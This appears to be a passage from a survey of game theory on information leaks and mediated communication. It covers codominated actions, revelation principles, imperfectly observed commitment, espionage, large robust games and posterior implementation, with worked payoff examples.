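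Codominated actions, a concept from Myerson's 1986 paper, help describe what a mediator can achieve in general. An action is codominated if no belief could make a player willing to take it, given what she has observed and the assumption that nobody will take a codominated action later. Because this definition refers to itself, the formal version applies to a list of actions for the various players and histories. The relevant beliefs, about the mediator's plan and past events, are those under which he may recommend a listed action now but will never do so later. A list qualifies if, under each of these beliefs, some player would gain by disobeying a recommendation to take a listed action. An action is codominated if it is on at least one qualifying list.

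In the example, punishing is codominated after a match, because player 1 cannot have chosen C, but not after a mismatch, because she might have chosen it. This is true even though C is itself codominated for her, since the definition restricts only beliefs about future actions.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem is that an outcome can arise in a sequential equilibrium, under some communication system, if and only if it arises in a Nash equilibrium in which players report honestly, follow their recommendations and never take a codominated action. A researcher can therefore delete the codominated actions from the game tree and solve the linear conditions for a communication equilibrium in what remains. She still searches among direct mechanisms, although implementing the result as a sequential equilibrium may require extra messages.

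The principle itself holds for sequential equilibrium in several classes of games:

- games with a single player besides the mediator
- games of pure adverse selection, in which players have private information but take no actions of their own
- games of pure moral hazard, in which players take hidden actions but have no private information to report
- some games of social learning, in which players receive signals about a state of the world fixed at the start
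- games in which the equilibrium never lets one player detect another's deviation with certainty

This failure does not affect auctions or Myerson's trading example, because they involve only adverse selection. It concerns games with several players, several stages, and both private information and hidden actions. The revelation principle also holds in all finite multistage games for one of the more permissive versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

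These results depend on a mediator who can make mistakes. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* studies a mediator who cannot, so a player who receives an unexpected message must conclude that another player has deviated. Type reports and recommendations are not enough in that case either.

### Recommendations that become public after each stage

A mediator may be able to keep a recommendation private only until the players have acted. Ewerhart and Zeng (2026), in *Mediated subgame perfect equilibrium*, study players who repeat the same game forever and observe one another's actions. At the end of each stage, all private messages and the mediator's internal records become public. They prove that the revelation principle still holds.

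In the game of chicken, a recommendation has to stay secret only until both drivers have moved. Publishing it afterwards cannot change their moves, just as opening sealed bids after the last bid is in cannot change the bids. But in a game with several stages, publishing recommendations after each stage means the mediator can no longer keep them secret for use in the next.

*Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Prokopovych and Smith, 2004) had earlier reached a similar result by assuming that players ignore old private messages. Each stage then reduces to a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of future play. The paper's example is two rounds of a game like chicken. If both players yield, each gets 8. If only one dares, she gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both dare, each gets 0. Second-round payoffs count half as much as first-round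 payoffs.

The mediator wants both players to yield in the first round. If they do, he privately draws one of the three outcomes other than the crash for the second round, each with probability 1/3, giving each player an expected payoff of 20/3 in that round. If one player dares alone in the first round, he recommends the equilibrium that gives her 2 in the second. By daring, she would gain 2 now and lose ½·(20/3 − 2) = 7/3 later, so she yields.

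A public coin toss between the two lopsided equilibria is worth only 6 to each player. If the second round counts half as much as the first, the later loss from daring is ½·(6 − 2) = 2, which equals the gain. Public messages therefore work only if the second round has a weight of at least ½, whereas private messages work with a weight as low as 3/7.

Public messages sometimes do better than private recommendations. In one of Prokopovych and Smith's infinitely repeated games, private recommendations support payoffs that public lotteries cannot. In another, public lotteries support every payoff that private recommendations do, and others too, because the players can base later play on past public messages. In Ewerhart and Zeng's model, players also see the old messages, but only after acting on them.

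Ewerhart and Zeng also worked out which payoffs their mediator can support. The conditions depend on a version of the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player. This version can be computed with a linear program. The conditions are the standard ones for two sufficiently patient players, but are strictly more permissive in general.

### An analyst who does not know what players observe

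In these models, everyone knows when each message becomes visible. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, instead consider an analyst who knows the rules of a game but not what the players observe. For example, central banks lend to commercial banks through regular auctions. The auction format is on record, but there is no record of what the bidders learn and tell one another from week to week. The analyst starts from a base game and allows for every expansion of it. An expansion has the same moves and payoffs, but the players receive additional signals, which may concern the state of the world, past signals or the other players' past actions.

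Makris and Renou proved that the outcomes of all equilibria of all expansions are exactly the Bayes correlated equilibria of the base game. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris had introduced this concept for single-stage games. In such an equilibrium, an imaginary mediator who knows everything that has happened recommends an action to each player at each stage, and players who have always obeyed are willing to obey again. The mediator needs no reports from the players, so their honesty is not at issue. He represents whatever the players might observe. To prove the theorem, Makris and Renou add a dummy player who sees everything and reports it to a mediator, then apply the revelation principle of Myerson and Forges to the enlarged game.

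In their example, player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing her choice. Her payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | less than 1, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 can't see player 1's move, B is better for player 1 whatever he does, so she plays B, he plays R, and each gets 1. If player 2 sees her move, he answers T with L and B with R, so she chooses T and both get 2.

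Player 1 does better still if player 2 learns less. Suppose she privately sees a signal, t or b with equal probability, and he learns only whether her action matched it. If it matched, he thinks T and B equally likely, expects 1 from either reply, and is willing to play L. If it did not, he plays R, which is optimal if he believes she probably chose B. After t, she gets 2 by playing T and would get 1 by playing B. After b, she plays B and gets 3. Her average payoff is 5/2, and his is 1. No other signals can give her more, because player 2 can always secure 1 by playing R.

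If player 2 moves first and player 1 still cannot see his choice, the base game is essentially unchanged, since neither player sees the other's move in either version. But player 2 cannot learn player 1's move from a signal, because player 1 has not yet moved, so the only possible outcome is B and R, with a payoff of 1 each. The order of unobserved moves therefore matters once players may learn more than the rules provide for.

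The analyst asks only what can happen under some signals and some equilibrium. When player 1 moves first, the analyst can predict that she will get between 1 and 5/2 and that player 2 will get between 1 and 2, because each of these extremes is possible. A designer who fears leaks, like those Häfner and colleagues study, faces a stricter requirement, because the mechanism must work whatever the players see.

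### Several designers with the same players

A designer also loses control of what players know when other designers can talk to them. Economists call competing designers principals and the players agents. An agent who deals with two sellers knows what each has offered, and her best report to one may depend on the other's offer. Han (2023) explains in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* that it is generally not enough for a principal to ask agents for their types. Asking about the rival's mechanism as well leads to an infinite regress, because that mechanism may depend on the first principal's, which depends on the rival's, and so on.

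In 1999, Larry Epstein and Michael Peters showed how to avoid the regress. They constructed a class of universal mechanisms, which use very complex messages that can describe the rivals' mechanisms, and proved that any equilibrium outcome of competition between principals can also arise when the principals offer only mechanisms from this class.

In 2010, Takuro Yamashita gave a simpler description, in which each agent recommends a direct mechanism to each principal and the principal runs the one that most agents recommend. If one principal deviates, the agents can punish her by recommending mechanisms to the other principals that hurt her. With three or more agents, the principals can sustain any deterministic, incentive-compatible outcome that gives each principal more than a certain minimum payoff.

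Han simplified the messages further for agents whose payoffs are a sum of separate terms, one for each principal's action. These agents need only report their types and name any principal who has deviated, provided that a principal may also send a message to her own mechanism.

Epstein, Peters and Yamashita all assumed that principals announce their rules publicly and that private messages go only from agents to principals. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) let principals send private messages too. Each principal can commit to a rule with a random element and tell different agents different things about the random outcome. For example, an auctioneer might disclose her reserve price, the lowest bid she will accept, to only some bidders. Such disclosures cannot change what is achievable when a single principal makes all the decisions, but they have two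 effects when there are several principals.

Private disclosures can protect a principal from punishment. In an example with two principals whose interests are directly opposed, public mechanisms allow equilibria in which one of them gets her lowest feasible payoff. She can avoid this by telling only one agent her rule. That agent's interests then coincide with hers, and he no longer helps to hold her payoff down.

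Private disclosures can also support outcomes that no public mechanism can. In another example, two principals want to coordinate their decisions with each other and with the agents' types. The agents have to carry information about the first principal's decision to the second, but the decision must not become common knowledge among them before they report. The first principal can split the information between agents. If her decision is 0 or 1, for instance, she could give one agent a random 0 or 1 and tell another only whether the decision matches that digit. Neither agent alone learns anything about the decision, but the second principal can work it out by combining their reports.

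Universal mechanisms leave out some possible outcomes, and some equilibria in public mechanisms disappear once principals can inform agents privately. Attar and colleagues proved a new revelation principle that accounts for both effects. Each principal sends every agent a private signal, a number between 0 and 1, and asks him to report his original type and the signals he has received from the other principals, which together form his extended type. Every equilibrium outcome of competition with private disclosures can also arise in this game, with agents reporting honestly and principals choosing their mechanisms without randomising. They also proved that further rounds of signals and reports do not change the set of equilibrium outcomes. One round is enough because agents can report in advance how they would have responded in each round, and the principals' signals can together reproduce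 the randomness of the longer exchange.

The proof requires at least two agents, so that no single agent can learn the combined result from his own signals. It also assumes, as is usual, that agents do not communicate with one another. If the two agents in the digit example compared their signals, they would both know the decision before reporting to the other principal, and the coordination would fail.

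## Games in which a move may be seen

Leaks also matter in games that nobody designed. A firm setting its output may worry that a rival will learn its decision before making its own, and a general may suspect that the enemy has read his orders. The players have to allow for the leak themselves, as the buyer did in Myerson's trading example when she knew that the seller could look.

### A first move seen through noise

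Suppose that two firms, a leader and a follower, each choose between two levels of output. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower: low | Follower: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: high** | 6, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Leader: normal** | 8, 4 | 4, 6 |

These payoffs are from an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), and we have divided them by 0.8 to give whole numbers. If the follower cannot see the leader's choice, normal output is better for her whatever he does, so both choose normal. She gets 4 and he gets 6. If he can see her choice, he chooses low when she chooses high, and normal when she chooses normal. She therefore chooses high and gets 6. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in 1934.

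Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what remains of the leader's advantage if the follower sees her move imperfectly. Suppose he receives a signal, "high" or "normal", that is wrong with a small probability ε. If he is certain that she chooses high, he will treat a signal of "normal" as an error and choose low anyway. But then she can switch to normal output and get 8. So she cannot choose high for certain in any equilibrium, however small ε is. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is the one from the simultaneous game, with payoffs of 4 and 6. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

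van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. Suppose that the leader chooses high with probability 1 − ε. A signal of "normal" is then equally likely to be a false report of high output, with probability (1 − ε)ε, or a true report of normal output, with probability ε(1 − ε). At even odds, the follower expects 3.5 from either reply, so he is willing to randomise. After a signal of "high", he chooses low. The leader is also indifferent if he answers "normal" with low output with probability

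(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

With 10 per cent noise this probability is 0.375, and the leader expects 5.75 from either choice. With 1 per cent noise she expects about 5.98, and her payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff of 6 as the noise vanishes.

The noisy game has a third equilibrium, close to the simultaneous one, so the players could end up with or without a first-mover advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two theories of equilibrium selection into one that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag (2001) and a co-author studied how players might learn to play the game and found that almost all the learning processes they tried allow the equilibrium without the advantage.

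Huck and Müller's experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens over Bagwell. Each version of the game had 20 leaders and 20 followers, all economics students, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With a perfect signal, the number of leaders choosing high went from 15 in the first round to 14 in the fifth, a result Huck and Müller attributed mainly to boredom. With 1 per cent noise, it rose from 13 to 19, and with 10 per cent noise, from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction looked plausible when the noise was easy to notice, but only until the players had some experience.

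The mixed equilibrium does not restore the leader's advantage in every setting. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games that can have several leaders and followers. They proved that, barring coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the perfectly observed game is approximately an equilibrium outcome when observation is slightly noisy. An outcome is subgame perfect if it results from plans that are optimal for every player after any sequence of moves. But Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that this result fails if the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price.

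### Paying to look

In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), one of two players can buy noisy information about the other's strategy before play begins. To see how this affects payoffs, suppose that the follower in the example above can pay a price k < 1 to learn the leader's output exactly. He will not pay to learn something he already knows, so he spies in equilibrium only if the leader randomises.

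There are three equilibria:

| Leader chooses high | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | never looks, chooses normal | 4 | 6 |
| with probability k/2 | looks half the time, otherwise chooses normal | 4 | 6 − 5k/2 |
| with probability 1 − k/2 | looks half the time, otherwise chooses low | 6 | 3 + k/2 |

In the last equilibrium, high output gives the leader 6 whether or not the follower looks. Normal output gives her 4 if he looks and 8 if he does not, for an average of 6. The follower gains 2 by looking if she has chosen normal and nothing if she has chosen high, so looking is worth 2·(k/2) = k, which equals its price. Being able to spy reduces his payoff by almost half from the 6 he would get if he could never look. The reduction is larger when the price of spying is low, because the leader then chooses high more often.

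Solan and Yariv characterised all the distributions of payoffs that can arise from such equilibria when the signal may be noisy. As in the example, the spy must respond optimally to each signal, and the information must be worth what she pays for it. The other player must expect the same payoff from every action he uses, and no more from any other, given how each action affects the signal and the spy's response. Spying therefore makes the players' actions depend on each other, as a mediator's private recommendations do, but the signal results from the spied-on player's own action rather than a mediator's choice.

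*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of looking at the leader's move removes the value of commitment in many standard games, including the usual models of competition in quantities. Players get the same equilibrium payoffs as if the move were hidden. The last equilibrium in the table above shows that this is not true of every game. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

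### A small chance of being seen

A move may be hidden most of the time but occasionally fully visible, rather than always observed with noise. Robson (1994) used this possibility to select among equilibria in *An Informationally Robust Equilibrium for Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Games*. He added a small probability that one player sees the other's action before choosing her own. An equilibrium of the original game is informationally robust if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probability shrinks to zero.

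In the following game, player 1 chooses the row and her payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

If moves are hidden, player 2 plays L in every equilibrium. Player 1 is then indifferent between T and B, and L remains optimal for player 2 as long as player 1 plays T with probability at most ½. There are therefore infinitely many equilibria, with expected payoffs for player 2 ranging from ½ to 1. One might expect player 1 to choose B, since it is never worse for her than T.

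Now suppose player 2 sees her move with a small probability ε. If he sees T, he answers R and she gets 3. If he sees B, he answers L and she gets 1. If he always played L when he saw nothing, she would strictly prefer T, and he would then want to play R. In the only equilibrium, he plays R with probability 2ε/(1 − ε) when he sees nothing, which makes her indifferent, and she plays T with probability ½, which makes him indifferent. As ε shrinks, he almost always plays L, but she still plays T half the time. The small chance of a leak selects the equilibrium that is worst for player 2 among all those with hidden moves.

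This method can rule out an equilibrium only if some player is indifferent in it. If every player would strictly lose by changing her move, a sufficiently small chance of a leak cannot outweigh that loss, and the equilibrium survives.

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, used the same possibility to explain why anyone would randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent among the actions she uses, so she has no strict reason to choose them with the equilibrium probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern thought that players randomise to conceal their intentions. Harsanyi thought that each player may have a definite reason for her choice, and that the choice looks random only to an opponent who does not know the reason.

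In Reny and Robson's model, a player's type is the probability she assigns to her opponent's finding out her strategy, including any randomisation. They proved that, for almost all payoffs, each regular equilibrium of the original game can be approximated by an equilibrium of this model in which almost every type strictly prefers her strategy. ("Regular" is a technical condition that excludes certain degenerate equilibria.) In matching pennies, a player who might be found out strictly prefers to toss a coin. In a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, a player who thinks discovery likely goes to her favourite place, since an opponent who finds out will follow her. A player who thinks discovery unlikely goes to the other place if her opponent is slightly more likely to be there than in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Neither type randomises, but her opponent does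 not know which type he faces.

### Doubts about who can see

Reny and Robson still assume a common prior over the chances of discovery. In practice, a player may be sure that nobody can see her move and yet suspect that her opponent thinks otherwise. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, allow for any such beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs, in two-player games. They assume only that the players are rational, that they believe each other to be rational, and so on without end. One of their examples is this:

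| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If it is common knowledge that moves are hidden, rationality rules out no action, because each action is the best reply to some action of the other player. Player 1 chooses U and player 2 chooses L if it is common knowledge that player 2 sees player 1's move.

Suppose that moves are hidden and both players know it, but player 2 thinks that player 1 takes it to be common belief that he can see her move. He then expects her to play U, so he plays L. If player 1 believes that player 2 reasons this way, she expects L and plays U. The same argument applies at every higher level. So even if both players know that moves are hidden, both know that both know, and so on for any finite number of levels, a doubt at some higher level can leave each of them with only one rational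 choice.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin proved that this is typical if everyone knows that player 2's move cannot leak. Player 1 then gets her favourite outcome for all beliefs in an open and dense set. The set is open, so a small enough change in beliefs leaves the prediction intact, and dense, so it contains beliefs arbitrarily close to any others, including common knowledge that moves are hidden. The theorem covers every game in which the Stackelberg outcome with player 1 leading is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that certain payoff ties do not occur.

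This may explain a puzzling experimental result. In a game with two equilibria, each preferred by a different player, Cooper and colleagues found in 1993 that 62 per cent of row players and 65 per cent of column players chose the action from their own preferred equilibrium. When the row players chose first, but the column players could not see their choices, the figures were 88 and 30 per cent. In standard theory, the order of unobserved moves should make no difference. Penta and Zuazo-Garin suggest only that people may behave as if they reasoned through long chains of beliefs, not that they actually do so.

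If either player's move might leak, the prediction in the three-by-three game is weaker. Under typical beliefs, the players avoid D and R, but they may reach either of the other two outcomes on the diagonal or fail to match. The prediction is again unique if the same outcome would result whichever player led. This holds in coordination games with a single efficient equilibrium and in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium without randomising. In zero-sum games, the prediction supports the old advice to choose the action with the best worst case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified that advice by the danger of a leak, but here it applies even to players who are sure there is no leak, sure that the other is sure, and so on up to any finite level.

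For other games, the predictions that survive come from a step-by-step construction. The researcher starts with the action each player would choose as an observed leader. She then adds any action aᵢ that is the unique maximiser of

p·E[uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ)] + (1 − p)·uᵢ(aᵢ, bⱼ(aᵢ))

for some probability p that the move stays hidden and some belief about aⱼ over the opponent's actions already on the list. Here bⱼ(aᵢ) is the opponent's best reply if he sees aᵢ. When there is nothing left to add, she discards all other actions and then repeatedly removes those that are not best replies to what remains.

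A fixed chance of a leak also narrows the moves a player might make. Suppose player 1 in the three-by-three game thinks her opponent sees her move with some probability, and otherwise has doubts like her own. If that probability is above ½, she must play U, because it guarantees her more than 2, the most she could hope for from M. Between ¼ and ½ she may play U or M, and at ¼ or below she may play any move.

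The theorem about the first mover's advantage does not apply to the leader and follower considered earlier, because the leader's high output is not an equilibrium choice in the simultaneous game. Compared with high output, normal output earns her 2 more if the follower cannot see her move and 2 less if he can, so she chooses high only if she thinks the chance that he sees it is above ½. Bagwell's argument does not apply here either, since a follower who sees her move sees it without error. If the players' beliefs are close to common belief that he can see it, the Stackelberg outcome remains the only prediction.

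All these results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 that if players can have similar doubts about payoffs, and those doubts are varied enough, no robust prediction can exclude anything that common belief in rationality allows. Penta and Zuazo-Garin's results still hold under more limited doubts. In the three-by-three game, for example, the numbers can be sums of money and the players can be unsure of each other's attitude to risk, as long as everyone knows that both prefer more money to less.

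### Many players

When a game has many players, it may hardly matter who sees whose moves. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proved that the equilibria of many large simultaneous games remain approximate equilibria even if players move in sequence, see some of each other's moves, revise their choices, make commitments or talk.

In his example, each player buys one of two computers, I or M, and is equally likely to prefer either. She gets 0.1 for buying the one she prefers, plus 0.9 times the proportion of other players who buy the same one as her. If all the players choose simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for each to buy her favourite. With two players, this fails if one can see the other's purchase before choosing. If the other player bought the computer she likes less, she gets 0.9 for matching that purchase and only 0.1 for buying her favourite. With many players, someone who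 sees all the others' purchases will regret buying her favourite only if more than 5/9 of them bought the other computer. The probability of this is about 14 per cent with 100 opponents and about 0.02 per cent with 1,000.

Kalai's theorem has four conditions:

- The numbers of possible types and actions are finite and do not grow with the number of players.
- The players' types are statistically independent.
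- A player's payoff depends on her own type and action and on the proportions of other players with each combination of type and action, but not on who they are.
- A small change in these proportions has only a small effect on any player's payoff, and the same bound on this effect holds in all the games considered.

Players need not be alike in other ways, since they can have different payoff functions and different probabilities of being each type.

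Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and "nearly" allows for both a small gain from deviating and a small probability of a larger one. Suppose players in the altered game choose as they would have in the simultaneous one and never revise. For any small gain ε, there are constants A and B, with B below 1, such that the probability that any player ever reaches a point at which she could gain more than ε by deviating is at most A·Bᵐ, where m is the number of players. This bound shrinks exponentially with the number of players, and the same constants work for every equilibrium and every alteration of the rules.

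In the first of the proof's two steps, everyone moves simultaneously, then sees all types and actions and has one chance to revise. By the law of large numbers, the proportions of types and actions are almost certainly close to what each player expected. Small changes in these proportions have little effect on payoffs, so each player almost certainly has little to gain by revising. Let ρ be an upper bound on the probability that any player could gain more than ε by revising.

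The second step extends this to partial information, which can cause regret where full information would not. Kalai's example is a parent who decides not to insure a child's car. He will probably never learn of an accident, but he will worry on any night when the child is late home. In the altered game, a player can gain at most 1 by deviating in the bad cases, where full information would reveal a gain above ε, and at most ε in all others. She can therefore expect to gain more than ε + ζ only at points where she gives the bad cases a probability above ζ. Since their overall probability is at most ρ, she reaches such points with probability at most ρ/ζ. For n players the bound is nρ/ζ, which still goes to zero because ρ falls exponentially. The argument relies on the other players following their prescribed strategies whatever they see, so that her deviation does not change what they do.

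This is also why the result concerns Nash equilibrium and not subgame perfection. Suppose a million women choose in turn between computers M and I, followed by a million men. Everyone wants to match the others, but the women prefer to match on M and the men on I. Everyone choosing I is an equilibrium, but reasoning backwards from the last man shows that the only subgame-perfect outcome is for everyone to choose M. With one woman and one man, the woman need only count on the man to follow her, but with a million of each, at least a million players must deviate before sticking to I becomes a mistake for anyone.

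Large numbers do not help if one player is pivotal. Suppose player 1 is an expert who buys the computer she prefers, and the others want only to match her choice. They copy her if they can see her choice, however many of them there are, and otherwise they may as well choose at random. The fourth condition fails because one player's choice changes everyone else's payoff from 0 to 1.

It also matters whether players' types are independent. In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) give the example of people deciding whether to go out on the night of a television programme. Each person has a one-in-three chance of being indifferent to the programme, and indifferent people want to go out only if fewer than half of the others do. The rest know whether the programme is good, and go out only if it is bad. Because they all make the same choice, the indifferent people can badly misjudge the size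 of the crowd even in a very large population. If the same people play every day and the quality of the programme changes little, they learn to predict the crowd.

Researchers have since relaxed the other conditions. Carmona and Podczeck extended the first step of the proof to infinite sets of types and actions in 2012. In 2015, Deb and Kalai proved it without requiring that payoffs be independent of the other players' identities, as long as no player has much influence on another's payoff. Gradwohl and Reingold showed in 2014 that, in games where each player has little influence, equilibrium strategies remain nearly optimal even if a small but fixed fraction of the players behave arbitrarily.

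An auction for a single object does not meet the condition on influence, since one rival's bid can decide whether a bidder wins, however many other bidders there are. A 2010 result by Gradwohl and Reingold applies if values are independent and the number of possible bids is finite. It allows any payoffs, but assumes that each player sees the types and actions of only a random selection of the others. If the selection is not too large, a player is unlikely to gain much from seeing it. A bidder who sees a few bids at random will usually miss the highest one, but someone who intercepts bids on purpose will look for it.

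## How leakage-proofness differs from ex-post and dominant-strategy incentives

A pattern of leakage specifies which players see others' supposedly simultaneous moves before making their own. A mechanism is leakage-proof if, for every such pattern, it has an equilibrium in which players who have followed the prescribed play ignore what leaks. Häfner and colleagues proved that a designer who cannot control leaks needs this property to guarantee each type a fixed interim payoff. Several older conditions also require players to remain content with their moves after learning something about one another, but the conditions differ in what players learn. Demanding too much protection can reduce the designer's revenue, and demanding the wrong kind can produce a mechanism that fails when moves leak.

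### Messages that nobody wants to take back

*Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (Green and Laffont, 1987) studies two people considering a joint venture, each with private information about its prospects. They first talk without commitment, then sign a contract or walk away. By the time they sign, each has heard the other's message, so the talks can end only when neither wants to change her own message.

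Let player i's private signal be θᵢ, and let vᵢ(θ₁, θ₂) be the value of the venture to her, which rises with both signals. Walking away is worth zero. After messages m₁ and m₂, the venture goes ahead with probability g(m₁, m₂). The players' strategies form a posterior equilibrium if, for every pair of messages they might send, m₁ maximises

E[v₁(θ₁, θ₂) | θ₁, m₂] · g(m, m₂)

over all messages m available to player 1, and m₂ satisfies the matching condition for player 2. In a Bayesian equilibrium, m₁ has to be best only on average over the messages that player 2 might send.

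For example, suppose the signals are independent and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The venture is worth a player's own signal plus half of the other's, minus 0.75. Each player says yes or no, and the venture goes ahead if both say yes. It is a posterior equilibrium for each to say yes if her signal is at least 0.4. A player who hears yes learns that the other's signal is between 0.4 and 1, so she expects it to be 0.7. If her own signal is exactly 0.4, she expects a payoff of 0.4 + 0.35 − 0.75 = 0. She therefore wants to say yes if her signal is higher than 0.4 and no if it is lower. If she hears no, the venture does not go ahead whatever she says.

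The direct version of this mechanism does not work. Suppose the players report their signals and the venture goes ahead if both reports are at least 0.4. A player with a signal of 0.45 who sees a report of 0.45 knows she would lose 0.075 from the venture, so she claims a signal below 0.4. In the yes-or-no version, she learns too little to object. Green and Laffont concluded that the revelation principle does not hold for posterior equilibrium, because honest reports of types reveal too much. A designer can often do better with fewer messages, although she then has less room to adapt the decision to what the players know.

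Green and Laffont proved that under any rule that can arise in this way, the venture goes ahead with one of only two probabilities, except for signals that have probability zero. This is because a player who has heard the other's message wants the highest available probability if she expects to gain from the venture and the lowest if she expects to lose, so she has no reason to choose one in between.

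On a diagram with player 1's signal on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, a descending staircase separates the two regions. Each vertical step is at a signal where player 1 expects a payoff of exactly zero, given that player 2's signal lies along the step. The horizontal steps satisfy the same condition for player 2. The staircase in the example has one vertical step and one horizontal step, both at 0.4. Longer staircases need more messages. For example, player 1 might have one that blocks the venture, one that forces it through, and one that leaves the decision to player 2.

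With two players, requiring a posterior equilibrium mainly affects rules that use lotteries. Niemeyer (2023), in *Posterior Implementability in an N-Person Decision Problem*, proved that any rule two players can reach in a Bayesian equilibrium they can also reach in a posterior equilibrium, provided that the rule never randomises and that higher signals never make the venture less likely.

Much less is possible with three or more players. Niemeyer showed that score voting can then produce every possible rule. In score voting, each player submits a whole number from a fixed range, and the group goes ahead if the sum exceeds a quota. But if every player's message must matter, the only rules that work, outside special cases, are those that can arise in a Bayesian equilibrium of unanimity voting.

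Majority voting among three people illustrates the difficulty. A voter's answer matters only if the other two disagree, and she can see which of them said yes. If one of the two is better informed, a yes from him and a no from the other is stronger evidence in favor than the reverse. She would then want a different cutoff for voting yes in each case, but she has only one. Under unanimity, her answer matters only if everyone else says yes, so one cutoff is enough. Majority voting also works if all the voters are alike. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione found in 2000 that simultaneous and sequential majority voting are equivalent in such symmetric settings, and Niemeyer showed that this equivalence depends on exact symmetry.

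### Posterior equilibrium in auctions

Payments let a designer achieve more. *Optimality and robustness of the English auction* (Lopomo 2001) uses a standard model by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber in which bidders are alike and a high signal for one makes high signals for the others more likely. Under some further conditions, the English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, earns the seller the highest expected profit of any procedure with a posterior equilibrium. Lopomo's working paper of the same title also considers a version in which the auctioneer sets the reserve price only after one bidder remains. This version earns at least as much as any EPIC direct mechanism in which bidders are willing to take part.

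Posterior equilibrium can also work where ex-post incentives cannot be achieved. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) studied players whose signals have several dimensions and whose values depend on one another's signals. They proved that, outside special cases, the only rules without lotteries that satisfy EPIC are those that ignore the signals.

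Their note *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006) gives an auction to which this result does not apply. Each of two bidders has two independent signals, p and c, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The object is worth p + c·c′ to her, where c′ is her rival's second signal. They bid in a second-price auction and can see each other's bids. Since a bid is one number, it reveals only part of what the rival knows.

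A rival who bids 0.36, for instance, may have p = 0.36 and c = 0, or p = 0 and c = 0.9. Rivals who make this bid have an average c of 0.4. A bidder who sees it therefore expects the object to be worth p + 0.4c, and in equilibrium she bids more than 0.36 exactly when this expected value exceeds 0.36. She has no reason to change her bid. But suppose that her own signals are p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, so that she loses. If she learned that the rival's signals were 0 and 0.9, she would know that the object was worth 0.55 to her and would regret losing it at 0.36. (These figures are an original calculation. The note's own bid formula implies an average c of 0.42, because it gives equal weight to all the types who make the same bid.)

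If the seller has to sell the object, no EPIC mechanism can make the winner depend on the signals in this example. Sushil Bikhchandani observed that an EPIC mechanism can do so if the seller is allowed to keep the object.

What counts as a posterior equilibrium depends on what the players see. As Jehiel and colleagues point out, the concept coincides with ex-post equilibrium if everyone learns all the types, and with Bayesian equilibrium if nobody learns anything. *Private Posterior Implementation in Collective Decision Problems* (Harasha, 2024) defines an intermediate version in which the players see the group's decision but not the messages. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) uses "posterior equilibrium" differently, to mean that players don't regret being honest once they know all the others' types, which is ex-post incentive compatibility (EPIC).

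### The same idea in games with several moves

In Green and Laffont's model, each player sends one message. In a game with several moves, the counterpart of a message is a complete plan, and a condition that lets players see one another's plans is stricter than a designer needs to guard against leaks. In a Dutch auction, for example, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. A bidder who values the item at 60 and plans to accept at 30 would wait if she knew that her rival planned to accept at 20. But a leak here reveals only moves, so until someone accepts, she can learn only that nobody has accepted yet.

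Häfner and colleagues therefore introduced sequential posterior equilibrium, which applies Green and Laffont's condition to each move separately. Let ĥ be everything that a player would know at some point in the game if she could see all the earlier moves and also the moves that the others are making at that moment. Strategies s form a sequential posterior equilibrium if

E[uᵢ | θᵢ, ĥ; sᵢ, s₋ᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ | θᵢ, ĥ; s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ]

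for every player i, every type θᵢ, every ĥ that this type can reach by following the prescribed play, and every way s′ᵢ of continuing from there. The alternatives include plans that react to simultaneous moves the player expects to see later on. The strategy sᵢ ignores all such moves.

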